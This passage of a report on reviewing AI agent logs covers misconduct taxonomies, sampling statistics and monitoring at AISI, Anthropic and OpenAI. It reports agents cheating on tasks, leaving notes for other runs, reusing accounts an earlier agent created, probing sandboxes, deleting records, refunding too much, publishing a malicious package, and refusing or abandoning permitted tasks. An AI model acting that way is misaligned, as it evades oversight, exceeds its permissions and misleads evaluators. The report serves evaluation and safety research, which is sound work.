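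These figures are very uncertain because they cover ten incidents, but they suggest that a bare scale from "minor" to "severe" is not enough. Raters would probably agree more if each grade referred to something they could look up in the log, such as how much money the agent moved or whether anyone could reverse the action.

The right breadth for a definition depends on its purpose. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of searching for coding agents that delete databases. Such events are rare, so people can check every flag by hand, and the evaluator should use a broad definition because the main worry is missing one. Someone who wants to know whether a habit makes success less likely needs a more exact definition, because both false flags and missed cases would distort the result. Dubois and colleagues suggest starting with something as broad as "identify any errors" and narrowing it after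 seeing what turns up.

Broad definitions also cause errors when nobody rechecks the flags. AILuminate's judge models rarely pass a violating answer, but as a result they wrongly flag many safe ones. The reference system's score has the same bias, which offsets much of the effect on grades. A company that used the raw percentage of flagged answers to estimate its chatbot's failure rate would probably overestimate it.

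### Four behaviors on two lists

The table below classifies four behaviors from earlier sections using AILuminate's hazard list and MAST. The placements follow the published definitions, but some are debatable.

| Behavior | AILuminate | MAST |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in separate runs leave each other notes | No category | No category, unless the instructions forbade it |
| An agent publishes a malicious package on the real internet | Closest to nonviolent crimes, which includes hacking, but the test covers only what a chatbot writes in reply | Only by a stretch, as a failed check of whether the internet was real |
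| A chatbot becomes more flattering over a long conversation | No category, and the test has only one turn | No category |
| An agent refunds twice the permitted amount | No category | Failure to follow the task's instructions |

MLCommons designed AILuminate for chatbots, so it would be unfair to criticize it for missing the three agent behaviors. Its omission of flattery is harder to excuse, because flattery is a chatbot behavior.

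The notes are the hardest case to classify under MAST. Its categories describe ways in which agents fail to cooperate, such as ignoring one another or withholding information, but the problem with OpenAI's agents was that they cooperated very well. The newer list from Shekkizhar and colleagues comes closer to covering the notes because it includes some kinds of cooperation as misconduct, such as collusion between buyers.

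Only the refund has a fairly clear place on either list, but an agent that returned an answer in the wrong format would get the same MAST label.

### Criteria that change during grading

Even a carefully written definition may need to change once reviewers start reading the logs. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues had nine practitioners try a tool that helped them write criteria and grade a model's outputs. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out what they wanted the criteria to be only by grading, so they changed them as they went. The researchers called this criteria drift.

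A reviewer's criteria can drift during a log review, making the counts misleading. Suppose a reviewer is counting rule-breaking and decides at transcript 10 that reading a neighboring folder is harmless. By transcript 60, the reviewer has seen several agents do this just before deleting files, and starts to count it. A graph would show rule-breaking rising halfway through, even if the agents had behaved the same way throughout. The reviewer has to relabel the earlier transcripts.

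That study dealt mostly with short outputs, but the advice for agent logs now also assumes that criteria will change. Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a general question, reading examples, and gradually turning the question into a written set of conditions. Once the conditions are final, they recommend having people check the labels on transcripts that weren't used to write the conditions.

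The MIT pilot shows why the separate transcripts are needed. On the EU risk levels, four of the eight models tested agreed with the human reviewers less than chance would predict. The team had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 agreed with the two reviewers at least as much as they agreed with each other. But the team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents that prompted them, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new cases. The team plans to hold back some incidents in its next study.

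### Why lists lag behind behavior

Changing a benchmark's list of categories makes new results hard to compare with old ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 120 violating answers to AILuminate's 12,000 official prompts, a score of 1.0%. If MLCommons added a thirteenth category with 1,000 prompts, and the chatbot failed 50 of them, its score would rise to 1.3% even though the chatbot had not changed. To prevent such comparisons, MLCommons ties each official score to a release of the benchmark and requires developers to run all the prompts. These rules are sensible, but they mean that whenever a category is added, developers must run the full set again to get a comparable score.

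Labels are also expensive. Testing 109 models on 1,000 new prompts would produce 109,000 answers, and rating each answer three times would take 327,000 human ratings. AILuminate therefore relies on judge models, but people still have to label enough examples to train and check them.

Definitions also tend to come from what has already happened. MIT's tracker sorts reported incidents, so it cannot include behavior that remains unnoticed in a company's logs. New lists also borrow from old ones. In October 2026, MLCommons published a draft list of 25 ways that agents can mishandle private information. *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft builds on a legal taxonomy of privacy and on frameworks from NIST, the US standards agency. The draft adds to these by covering what agents collect and pass on as well as what they write in their answers.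 MLCommons aims to turn the draft into tests in 2027.

Evaluation categories can take a long time to draw up, as refunds show. In June 2025, MLCommons (2025) asked its community what evaluations they would need to decide whether to launch an agent in 2026 that could place orders or issue refunds. That December, a draft from MLCommons (2025) set out maturity levels for agent benchmarks, starting with systems that "may be capable" of the task. By then, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* had reported examples of agents refunding and charging the wrong amounts.

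Evaluators do eventually add missing categories. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety results for new models, now has a separate benchmark for reward hacking. The benchmark measures how often agents cheat in 25 ordinary scenarios and covers 20 models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, for example, cheated in 8.0% of runs.

### Whether better benchmarks would be enough

If so many behaviors go unscored because tests are poor, one answer is to write better tests instead of reviewing logs. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this would work in theory, and much of the evidence in earlier sections supports it. A grader that compared each refund with the airline's policy would have caught the doubled one, and removing the impossible tasks from ExploitGym would have eliminated the usual reason OpenAI's agents started looking for ways to cheat. An automatic check also costs less than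 reading transcripts and gives the same result every time.

They reply that designers cannot foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and success becomes harder to define. Their work on τ-Bench Airline supports this, since they found the benchmark's faults by going back to the logs.

Shekkizhar and colleagues built something close to the better benchmark the objection calls for. They score the state of the environment, the finished work and each agent's conduct separately, so an agent that produces a correct document but leaks confidential data passes on the work and fails on conduct. But the researchers developed their list of failure modes by reading transcripts, so their benchmark also shows what log review can contribute.

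The results also show that making a task more precise can hide a problem. In the legal scenarios, agents usually contacted a colleague when the task named the person who had the missing document, but often contacted nobody when it did not. A designer might reasonably regard the vaguer task as badly specified and add the colleague's name. The agents would then cooperate, and the benchmark would no longer test whether they look for help on their own.

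The objection is strongest for failures that people already know about. Once someone has found a failure in the logs, adding a check for it to the benchmark usually makes sense. But that doesn't help with failures nobody has found yet, and some well-designed benchmarks make those harder to find. AILuminate keeps its official prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on them. For the same reason, developers who take the official test get only the grades, and have to use a practice or demo version to see which answers failed.

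## Using an "other" category

A judge model that must choose from a fixed list of categories will put a case that fits none of them under the closest label, where it looks like an ordinary example of that category. An "other" category lets the judge set such cases apart. Dubois and colleagues suggest allowing one, with a written explanation for each case, because it can reveal patterns that researchers missed in their own reading.

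An "other" category is easy to add, but it works only if the judge uses it for new behavior and someone then reads the cases given that label. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models often don't use such a label when they should.

### What the label should mean

A judge may label a transcript "other" because the agent did something notable that no category covers. The judge may also use the label because the agent did nothing of interest, the log breaks off early, or it is unclear which of two labels fits. If "other" includes all of these cases, a reader will struggle to find the new behavior.

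In *Residual Categories*, the sociologist Star (2010) lists ten labels that surveys use for leftover answers, including "don't know", "refused to answer", "incoherent" and "none of the above". These answers can have very different causes, so it makes sense to keep them separate.

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that NVIDIA built for training models to detect unsafe chatbot conversations. Annotators could mark a text as "Safe", assign it to one or more of 12 hazards, or choose "Needs Caution" if there wasn't enough context to decide. They were to use "Other" only for text that was harmful in a way the 12 hazards didn't cover. A log review can copy this arrangement almost directly.

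### How NVIDIA turned "Other" entries into categories

Twelve annotators labeled 29,048 prompts and exchanges, with at least three annotations for each. An annotator who chose "Other" had to explain the choice and either pick from a set of further possible hazards or describe the hazard in their own words. The researchers later sorted these entries into nine new categories, including malware, fraud, manipulation, copyright violations and unauthorized advice.

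The team presents this as the discovery of new hazards, which is partly right, because annotators could pick from a prepared set and somebody had probably thought of some of the nine beforehand. The team also describes the new categories as sparse, and two of them, "Illegal Activity" and "Immoral/Unethical", are so broad that they could easily become "other" categories themselves.

To test whether the longer list helped, the researchers trained the same model on the same examples twice, once with all the categories and once with the nine new ones merged back into "Other". On four tests of detecting harmful text, the longer list raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.787 to 0.803. But after the researchers added 5,200 examples of a chatbot refusing harmful requests, the shorter list did slightly better, at 0.813 against 0.808.

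So the new categories did little to improve harm detection in general. That isn't a strong argument against them, because reviewers usually want a new category so they can count a behavior separately. They can't track malware requests, for example, if those are in the same category as plagiarism.

### Explanations, confidence and a reading schedule

The judge's explanation matters most. Dubois and colleagues advise having the judge write it before choosing a label. They also advise having the judge cite the relevant part of the transcript, since judges sometimes report things that aren't there. For "other", it also helps to have the judge name the closest category and say why it doesn't fit. A reader can then sort a few hundred cases without opening every transcript.

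*Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), which describes a collection of mathematical text for training models, shows the opposite approach. The researchers instructed a model to sort documents into six subjects or "other", answering in one word with no explanation. When the model invented a subject, they moved the document to "other". That is fine for a rough breakdown of a dataset, but anyone who wanted to know what the leftover documents had in common would have to reread them.

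The judge should give a confidence score with every label. *Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) uses a scale from 1, a forced guess, to 5, an obvious fit. In its system, several language models draft a list of categories for a collection of texts, and the system then tests the list on texts that none of the models has seen. Texts that fit no category get the label "none". The system normally accepts a list when, among other conditions, more than 85% of the test texts fit a category and the average confidence in every category is at least 4.

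How often reviewers should read the "other" category depends on what the logs are for. For a finished evaluation, one reading per batch is probably enough, ideally after the first few hundred transcripts, when the category list is likely to have the most gaps. Live monitoring needs more frequent readings. OpenAI's agents filled their July message board in less than a week, so a monthly reading could easily have come too late. Either way, one named person should be responsible for the readings, and the record should show when each case arrived and when someone read it.

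### When a group becomes a category

After reading the explanations, the reviewer groups similar cases, by hand or with software. It is best to decide in advance how large a group must be to become a category, because otherwise a busy team can keep putting off adding one. Löwe and Silcock require at least five test texts for every category before a list is final. Five similar cases would also be a reasonable starting point for a log review, though the number is somewhat arbitrary.

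A rule based only on numbers can leave rare but important cases in "other". Star describes the official list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand, which has 77 "not elsewhere classified" groups for jobs that too few people hold. By that rule, "Prime Minister" would go in one of these groups, and a health agency with a similar rule would file a few cases of bubonic plague under "other". The rule for logs therefore needs an exception for severity, and a single false witness statement to the police should be enough for a new category.

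If the reviewer decides against a new category, they should record the reason. Löwe and Silcock's system stores rejected proposals so that it doesn't investigate the same question twice. If the reviewer adds the category, the judge has to relabel the older transcripts, as after any other change to the criteria.

Reviewers also have to decide when a list is complete enough. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026), a study of how applications use the text they insert into a model's prompt, began with 15 labels. Two of its researchers checked them against 200 random examples and had to add ten more. They stopped after a second round produced no new labels. This stopping rule is practical, but the study rightly treats it as only a first sign of completeness, because a pattern that occurs once in 1,000 examples has about an 82% chance of being absent from a sample of 200.

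### Whether models choose "none of the above"

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, gave 28 language models multiple-choice exam questions with the correct answer replaced by "none of the above". Scores fell by 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3, for example, dropped from 90.8% to 65.7%. Scores hardly changed when the phrase replaced a wrong answer, so its presence alone didn't cause the drop. The drop was smallest in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer and check whether it is listed. It was much larger in subjects like business ethics, where the model has to compare the options, as a judge does when it labels a transcript.

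Those models are old by now. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three current decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text and are therefore a cheap way to label large collections. How often they chose "none of the above" depended on how plausible the wrong options were:

- With random, unrelated options, the models chose it in 93% to 100% of their answers.
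- With passages from the same question that didn't support the answer, they chose it in 79% to 88%.
- With human rights cases in which none of the ten listed articles had been violated, GPT-6 Luna Decisions chose it in 17%, Jev in 37% and Liquid d1 in 7%.

The legal cases are a hard test because each reached the court after someone alleged a violation. Some of the errors may therefore reflect poor legal judgment more than reluctance to choose "none". But these cases are probably the closest of the three to log review, because new misbehavior tends to resemble something already on the list. For example, an agent that leaves a note for another run has also saved a file.

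A judge can be confident even when it has forced a case into a category that doesn't fit. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found that six models that answer questions about videos were almost as confident after the right answer was removed as before, and that they gave "none of the above" a probability close to zero. Munot found that the decision models' average confidence in their choice was still between 0.49 and 0.87 when the list had neither a correct option nor "none of the above". Low-confidence cases are worth checking because it takes little time, but a high score is only weak evidence that the category fits.

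GPT-6 Luna Decisions returned no answer for 14,420 of 31,435 lists of random options and gave no reason. If a reviewer's software drops such refusals from the totals, it may also drop some cases that belong in "other".

Rewording the option can help. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini was right 37.6% of the time when the option read "Answer not found" and 49.4% of the time when the wording was that none of the options was correct. Training can also help. One method raised a small Llama model's score from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where "none of the above" was right, but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% on questions where a listed answer was right. Anyone who changes a judge's instructions to encourage "other" should therefore also test them on cases that fit the list.

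### A worked example

Suppose a judge model sorts 10,000 agent transcripts into a list of categories. In 100 of them, the agent leaves notes for agents in other runs, a behavior that none of the named categories covers. The judge puts 20 of these in "other", which holds 300 transcripts in all, and the remaining 80 in the nearest category, "saved temporary files".

| Where the reviewer looks | Transcripts | With notes | Share | Expected number in 300 |
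|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Other" | 300 | 20 | 6.7% | 20 |
| Accepted categories | 9,700 | 80 | 0.8% | 2.5 |
| All transcripts | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% | 3 |

Reading "other" is clearly worthwhile here because the judge put 20% of the transcripts with notes there, but only 3% of all transcripts. Those 300 transcripts include 20 of the 100 with notes, while 300 random transcripts would include only about three. If the judge had put fewer than three of the 100 in "other", random reading would have found more of them. At the rates Munot found for legal cases, "other" would contain between 7 and 37 of the 100.

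Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs contain notes, but only 20 of those runs are placed in "other". A reviewer who counts only those 20 will report that 0.2% of runs contain notes, when the true figure is 1%. The 20 are also unlikely to be typical. They may well be the most blatant cases, such as notes that openly address another agent, and a definition based on them could miss the rest.

The list would look sound by the usual measures. It covers 97% of the transcripts, well above an 85% threshold. Suppose "saved temporary files" contains 800 transcripts, and the judge gives the 80 with notes a confidence of 1 and the others an average of 4.5. The category still averages 4.15, so the reviewer would have to look at individual scores to see the problem.

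Reviewers therefore need to sample the accepted categories too. Dubois and colleagues recommend checking transcripts from every label and some in which a scanner flagged nothing. The reviewer can use the cases in "other" to decide where to begin, particularly if the judge has named the closest category for each. One in ten of the 800 transcripts under "saved temporary files" contains notes, so a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one with notes. The reviewer can then add the new category and run the judge again on all 10,000 transcripts.

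If the judge had forced all 100 into accepted categories, the notes would not have appeared under "other", and sampling would have been the only way to find them in this review.

### Cases that nobody examines

In *Enacting silence*, Star and Bowker (2007) define residual categories as those that a classification system cannot formally represent. They argue that silences form around the people in these categories, and that this is an ethical and political problem as well as a technical one.

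In a later essay, Star explains how this happens. Whoever designs a form decides that some information is irrelevant, and everyone else then uses the "other" box so they can work on their main problem. After a while, nobody thinks to look inside it. In the early years of AIDS, when doctors associated the disease with gay men, cases among blood transfusion recipients and health workers remained unexplained leftovers for several years, even though they were important evidence of how the disease spread.

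Most agent transcripts don't describe anyone's suffering, so the ethical side of the argument only partly applies to them. It applies more directly to chatbots. Before October 2025, OpenAI's baseline safety tests had no category for psychosis or emotional reliance, and people with those problems were in much the same position as the early patients.

Star also describes a homeless man in San Diego who sold his prescribed HIV drugs to buy food. He appears in the statistics as a patient receiving treatment. Like the 80 hidden transcripts, his case has an accepted label that gives nobody a reason to look further.

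She sees no simple remedy. Numerical rules miss rare but important events, and studying a single case can't show whether it belongs to a larger pattern. She writes that odd readings from a monitoring network become recognized phenomena only once they accumulate and someone notices them systematically. Reviewers therefore have a good practical reason to read the "other" category on a schedule and keep the old groups, since a case that means little in March may turn out by June to be the first of five similar ones.

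### Too large or suspiciously small

An "other" category can also grow until it is useless. *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to label more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments. The models were told to choose "Other" when the topic was unclear, and about 75% of the comments received that label. Some of those labels may be correct, because the seven remaining topics were subjects like sports and the economy, and many online comments concern none of them. But the models were also told to answer "No" when unsure about hate speech, and they marked only 1.85% of comments as hateful, compared with 9.2% in a human-checked reference.

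As the worked example shows, a large "other" category is less useful for finding new behaviors. If it holds 75% of all transcripts, a new behavior can be at most a third more common there than in the whole collection, even if the judge puts every case of it there. Reading it is then little better than reading transcripts at random. The easiest remedy is usually to give unclear cases their own label.

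An "other" category has no single correct size. A genuine "none" group makes up 18.2% of one public dataset that Löwe and Silcock used and 35.3% of another.

A very small "other" category looks like proof that the list of categories is complete, so the list's designers have a reason to keep "other" small. Software can also keep it small without anyone intending to mislead. *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (2026) describes a model that produced labels that weren't on the approved list, such as "return-issue", for 100 of 39,172 test examples. The live system changes frequent unapproved labels to the nearest approved one or discards them. The company needs consistent labels, but the unapproved ones were also suggestions for new categories. Saving the model's original answer alongside the corrected one would preserve those suggestions.

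If the judge in the worked example were told to use "other" only as a last resort, the category might shrink from 300 transcripts to 30, and the useful cases in it from 20 to two. Coverage would rise to 99.7% with no improvement in the list of categories. An outside reviewer should therefore ask for the judge's instructions and its labels from before any reassignment.

A more direct check uses the method of the multiple-choice experiments. The reviewer temporarily removes one category from the list, such as deleted records, and has the judge label 50 transcripts that people have confirmed belong in it. If only ten of them go to "other", the judge is putting about 80% of such cases in the wrong category. The rate for a new behavior may differ, so it helps to repeat the test with several categories.

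## Choosing transcripts and reading them by hand

An "other" category contains only what a judge model put there, so reviewers also have to read some transcripts themselves. They choose a sample, read it, note anything odd before naming it, group the notes and decide when to stop. They can notice behavior that no category or search term covers, but they read slowly, so what they can find depends largely on the sample.

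### Before the first transcript

In their guide, Dubois and colleagues advise reviewers to first learn how the grader scores the task, what tools and instructions the agent had, and what limits applied. Reviewers then look at metadata, such as message counts, errors and scores, before reading transcripts. Dubois and colleagues warn that people are often tempted to rush or skip the reading. They also warn that reading alone is not rigorous evidence, so reviewers still have to systematically count anything they notice.

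The collection also has to be complete. Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs in their worked example, which makes sense for checking a score. An open-ended review should keep them, because an agent that crashes its own environment leaves an incomplete run. Whole sets of transcripts can also be missing. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the July review missed the January break-in because an AI agent's search had selected the transcripts. The search had left out the break-in, so no sample of the selected transcripts, however large, could have included it.

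### Which transcripts to read

A random sample is the only simple way to find out how common a behavior is. Choosing transcripts for a particular feature makes some problems much easier to find but biases any count. Most of the options below come from Dubois and colleagues.

| Sample | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Common behavior of any kind, and roughly how common it is | Rare behavior, unless the sample is very large |
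| Spread across short and long transcripts | Habits that develop late in a run, and runs that end early | Behavior unrelated to length |
| Runs near a message or token limit | Loops, broken tools, impossible tasks and attempts to get around them | Misconduct that helps an agent finish quickly |
| Successes with very few steps | Looked-up answers, lucky guesses and faulty graders | Shortcuts that take a long time |
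| Hard tasks solved while easier ones fail | Leaked answers to the hard tasks, or faults in the easy ones | Cheating that works equally well on every task |
| Rare groups, oversampled | Problems among a few important cases | The overall rate, unless the reviewer reweights the results |

Agents usually stop when they succeed, so a short successful run isn't suspicious by itself. It is more useful to compare it with other successful runs of the same task. How informative a mismatch between results on hard and easy tasks is depends on the accuracy of the difficulty ratings, and a task that people find hard may be easy for a model. When a current model fails every one of many attempts at a task, Anthropic considers the task more likely to be broken than too difficult.

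Tasks with mixed results are also worth reading, since comparing a pass with a failure on the same task can show what made the difference. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) tests coding agents on programs rewritten without changing what they do. The researchers picked 12 of 20 transcripts by hand for features such as inconsistent results and large increases in steps or cost, and chose the other eight with help from a language model. A sample like that is good for finding explanations but can't show how often each one applies.

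If a reviewer oversamples one kind of conversation, the results have to be reweighted to estimate the overall rate. Suppose 500 of 10,000 chatbot conversations involve a mental health crisis. A random sample of 200 would contain only about ten, so the reviewer reads 100 crisis conversations and 100 others. The chatbot responds badly in ten of the first group and one of the second. The raw rate is 11 out of 200, or 5.5%, which is too high because crisis conversations are half the sample but only 5% of all conversations. Weighting each group's rate by its share of all conversations gives an estimate of 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1%, or 1.45%.

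*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that summarize medical research, handles this problem well. For each agent, the study took the nine lowest-scoring answers and six random ones, fixed the sample before anyone labeled it, and hid the scores during labeling. It warns that the share of sampled answers with a given failure does not estimate how common that failure is overall.

A reviewer with time for 200 transcripts could reasonably read 100 chosen at random and divide the rest among the targeted samples. A reviewer who keeps the two halves separate in the notes can use the random half for estimates.

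### How many transcripts to read

If a behavior appears in a fraction p of transcripts, the chance that n independently chosen transcripts all lack it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A behavior that appears in 1% of transcripts has about a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100, and about a 5% chance with a sample of 300. So a reviewer who reads 300 random transcripts and finds no cases can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. This upper bound is roughly 3/n, which gives 1.5% for 200 transcripts and 0.3% for 1,000.

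Rare behavior is impractical to find this way. If a behavior occurs once in 10,000 transcripts, a reviewer must read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 20 minutes each, that takes 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

The formula assumes readers recognize the behavior every time they see it. If they notice it only half the time, p falls by half and the required sample doubles to 60,000. Finding no cases in 300 transcripts then means only that the behavior's rate is probably below about 2%.

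### Why repeated runs count for less

Evaluators often run each task several times, and the attempts tend to resemble one another. Suppose an agent tries to leave its sandbox on every attempt at 1% of tasks, perhaps because those tasks are impossible. A reviewer who reads 300 transcripts has about a 5% chance of missing the behavior if each transcript comes from a different task, but about a 74% chance if they come from ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, because rereading the same task doesn't make the reviewer more likely to find it.

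Usually the attempts are partly alike. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of attempts per task, and ρ measures how alike attempts at the same task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 300 transcripts, ten attempts per task and a ρ of 0.5, the effective sample is about 55. If reviewers find no cases, the upper bound is about 5% instead of 1%.

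A shared environment can also connect runs. In Anthropic's example, several attempts fail because the same machine runs short of memory. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the saved project history from earlier attempts. Agents may also deliberately leave things for each other, as in the AISI incident, where later runs used accounts that an earlier agent had created.

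The easiest precaution is to sample as many different tasks as possible before including a second attempt at any of them. If the runs shared files or a network, the reviewer should also read some that happened around the same time, since a random sample will often include one half of an exchange but miss the other.

### Noting what is odd before naming it

Open coding is a method from qualitative research for analyzing material such as interviews. The researcher writes a short description, called a code, for each notable passage without choosing from a prepared list. In the next stage, axial coding, the researcher compares the codes and groups related ones into categories. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) adds a third stage, selective coding, and keeps a running codebook to compare each new code with earlier ones.

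A good first note describes specifically what the log shows. For example, "Saved a file addressed to whoever runs this next" is more useful than "Temporary file", which names a category and probably leaves out why the file was interesting.

*AgentRx* (2026), which studies why agents fail, has a practical format for these notes. Its annotators read each transcript step by step. For each failure, including those the agent later recovered from, they recorded the step number, a short concrete description and a reason. They then identified the critical failure, the first one the agent did not recover from.

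But *AgentRx* counts something as a failure only if the agent did not make progress toward a correct outcome. Under that definition, an annotator might ignore an agent that borrows another run's password, because the password helps. *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of agents that shop online, used a broader criterion. One researcher started with no list of behaviors and marked each place where the agent's thinking or conduct stopped serving the user's request. The transcripts came from a random sample of 200, so they included successful purchases. Three patterns recurred across models and tasks, and the team then tested each in a separate experiment. For instance, it moved a product into a sponsored slot to see whether agents stopped searching too early.

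Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach AI evaluation, have adapted open coding for companies that build products on language models. In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (2025), they recommend that beginners record the first failure in each transcript, because early errors often cause later ones. That works for debugging but not for finding misconduct. In the invented hacking run from the first section, the first failure is a missing scanning program, and a reader who stopped there would miss the deleted records.

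Researchers disagree about when to bring in a language model. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* used five models for the open coding, first separately and then together. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, want a person to annotate at least 30 transcripts first, because early suggestions can bias that person's judgment. After that, an AI agent can look for similar cases, and the person accepts or rejects each one. For an open-ended review, starting with a person seems safer, since the goal is to find what existing tools overlook. But a reviewer who has read 30 transcripts also has fixed ideas, and an agent told to find similar cases will mostly find behaviors the reviewer has already noticed.

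### When to stop

Qualitative researchers usually stop at saturation, when new material no longer produces new categories or changes old ones. Husain and Shankar recommend reading about 100 varied transcripts and continuing for as long as new ones are informative. A hundred is a sensible start for improving a product, where the common failures matter most. But a behavior must occur in at least 3% of transcripts to have a 95% chance of appearing in a random sample of that size. A run of 20 transcripts with nothing new is even weaker evidence, since the chance of finding something new in the next one could still be as high as 14%.

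The Good–Turing estimate gives a better idea of what remains. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War, and ecologists use related methods to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. In its simplest form, the chance that the next observation is of an unseen kind is:

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

If a reviewer has read 500 transcripts and seen 12 kinds of oddity exactly once each, the chance that the next transcript shows an unseen kind is about 12/500, or 2.4%. To see why, imagine setting aside each of the 500 transcripts in turn and treating it as the last one read. In 12 cases, it would have contained a kind of oddity that appeared in none of the other 499. (This assumes that the 12 oddities were in 12 different transcripts.)

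At that rate, reading another 100 transcripts would reveal about two new kinds, which is probably worth the effort. If only one kind had appeared exactly once, the estimate would be 0.2%, and the reviewer might do better switching to a targeted sample.

The estimate depends on how finely the reader divides the oddities, because merging several rare kinds into one category makes the list look more complete. It is also imprecise with so few cases, and the true chance could easily be 1% or 4%. Nor can it predict whether the next new kind will be a verbal habit or something as serious as a break-in.

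A second reader helps show what the first one missed, and qualitative researchers increasingly have several people code the same material and compare their results. According to *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis* (2024), agreement scores are a poor fit for open coding because they assume a correct answer, when the aim is to collect new insights. Differences between coders are therefore useful at this stage, although agreement matters once the categories are final.

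Reviewers can also use the overlap to estimate how many kinds of oddity they have missed, with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose two people separately read the same transcripts. One finds 20 kinds of oddity, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. Together they have found 25, so they have probably missed about five. The real number is likely to be higher, because both readers tend to notice the obvious kinds and miss the subtle ones.

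### AISI's review of 6,390 hacking transcripts

One of the most detailed published examples comes from AISI, which examined earlier tests of nine models from two developers, released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model attempted each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts in total. Many were longer than 10,000 words. If every transcript were that long, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take over 4,000 hours.

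AISI labeled the models A1 to A4 and B1 to B5. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once. Staff read a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks and found that B4 and B5 sometimes refused outright, while A1, B2 and B3 often started a task but later gave up, told the user what to do or asked for help. The solve rate therefore didn't measure ability alone. A1 was also oddly emotional, and one of its messages of resignation began "My dearest friend".

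The staff used these notes to decide what to measure across the full set. About 30% of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, but 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", so the length was not a sign of persistence. B4 usually entered the refusal into the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts, an average of about 85 per attempt. AISI concluded that it could not tell whether B4 was able to solve the tasks it never tried.

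The staff had also noticed that models seemed to write long messages when they gave up. The data supported this. A1, B2 and B3 wrote longer messages as runs continued and made fewer tool calls around those messages. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that two models called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although they were instructed to call one every turn.

The study shows that reading a few transcripts can be enough to find a common problem. If a model refuses in 30% of its runs, a reader has about a 97% chance of seeing at least one refusal in ten independent transcripts. The study is much weaker evidence about rare misconduct. Staff initially read only failed runs, so they could not have found a shortcut that led to a flag in that reading. They did check the length of every transcript and found none short enough to suggest that a model had guessed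 the flag immediately or that the grader was broken.

AISI acknowledges that it needed a stricter reading procedure. It would have liked readers to record whether each feature was present or absent, and to sample transcripts in a way that put statistical bounds on how common each feature was. It also says it mainly aimed to check claims about ability, not to understand the agents' behavior in general.

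### Who reads what at Anthropic and OpenAI

According to Anthropic's January 2026 guide, dedicated teams maintain the evaluation software, while domain experts and product teams write most of the tasks and run the tests. The company has built tools for viewing transcripts, which it says its staff read regularly. It recommends sorting through user feedback constantly, reading a sample of transcripts every week, and using formal studies with trained raters only to check judge models or grade subjective work.

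This is a sensible routine, but its main purpose is to check whether a test is fair. A weekly sample was unlikely to catch anything as rare as the January break-in.

When Anthropic reviewed the contractor chats that had bypassed its bioweapon filters, people read only a tiny share. The Next Web reports that Claude Sonnet 5 checked every human message and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from exercises in which testers asked for harmful content. Staff read the 62 unexplained transcripts and 30 random ones from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

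Reading all 62 was the right choice, because nobody had an innocent explanation for them. The sample of 30 supports a weaker conclusion, because if staff drew it from the other 378, up to about 35 of those could still involve misuse even if the sample showed none.

People at OpenAI also depend on a monitor to choose which transcripts they read. IT Brief UK reports that the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding transcripts over five months. About 1,000, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered moderate-severity alerts. These alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, went to members of the safety oversight and security response teams. Encouragingly, the monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, though this doesn't show how many cases both the employees and the monitor missed.

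### How reading goes wrong

Reading only failed runs is a mistake because successful runs can also be flawed. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites work by Sahoo and colleagues in which 10.7% of successful coding runs had a deficient process, such as blind retries or missing checks. At that rate, if 600 of 1,000 runs succeeded, a reviewer who read only the failures would miss about 64 flawed runs.

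Reviewers find it harder to avoid skipping the middle of a transcript. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading just the start and end of some transcripts so that reviewers can cover more of them, and this catches refusals and false final reports. But in the invented 400-step run, a reader who saw only the first and last 50 steps would learn about the missing program and the unlocked folder and miss the remark about being in a test, the probing of other machines and the deleted records.

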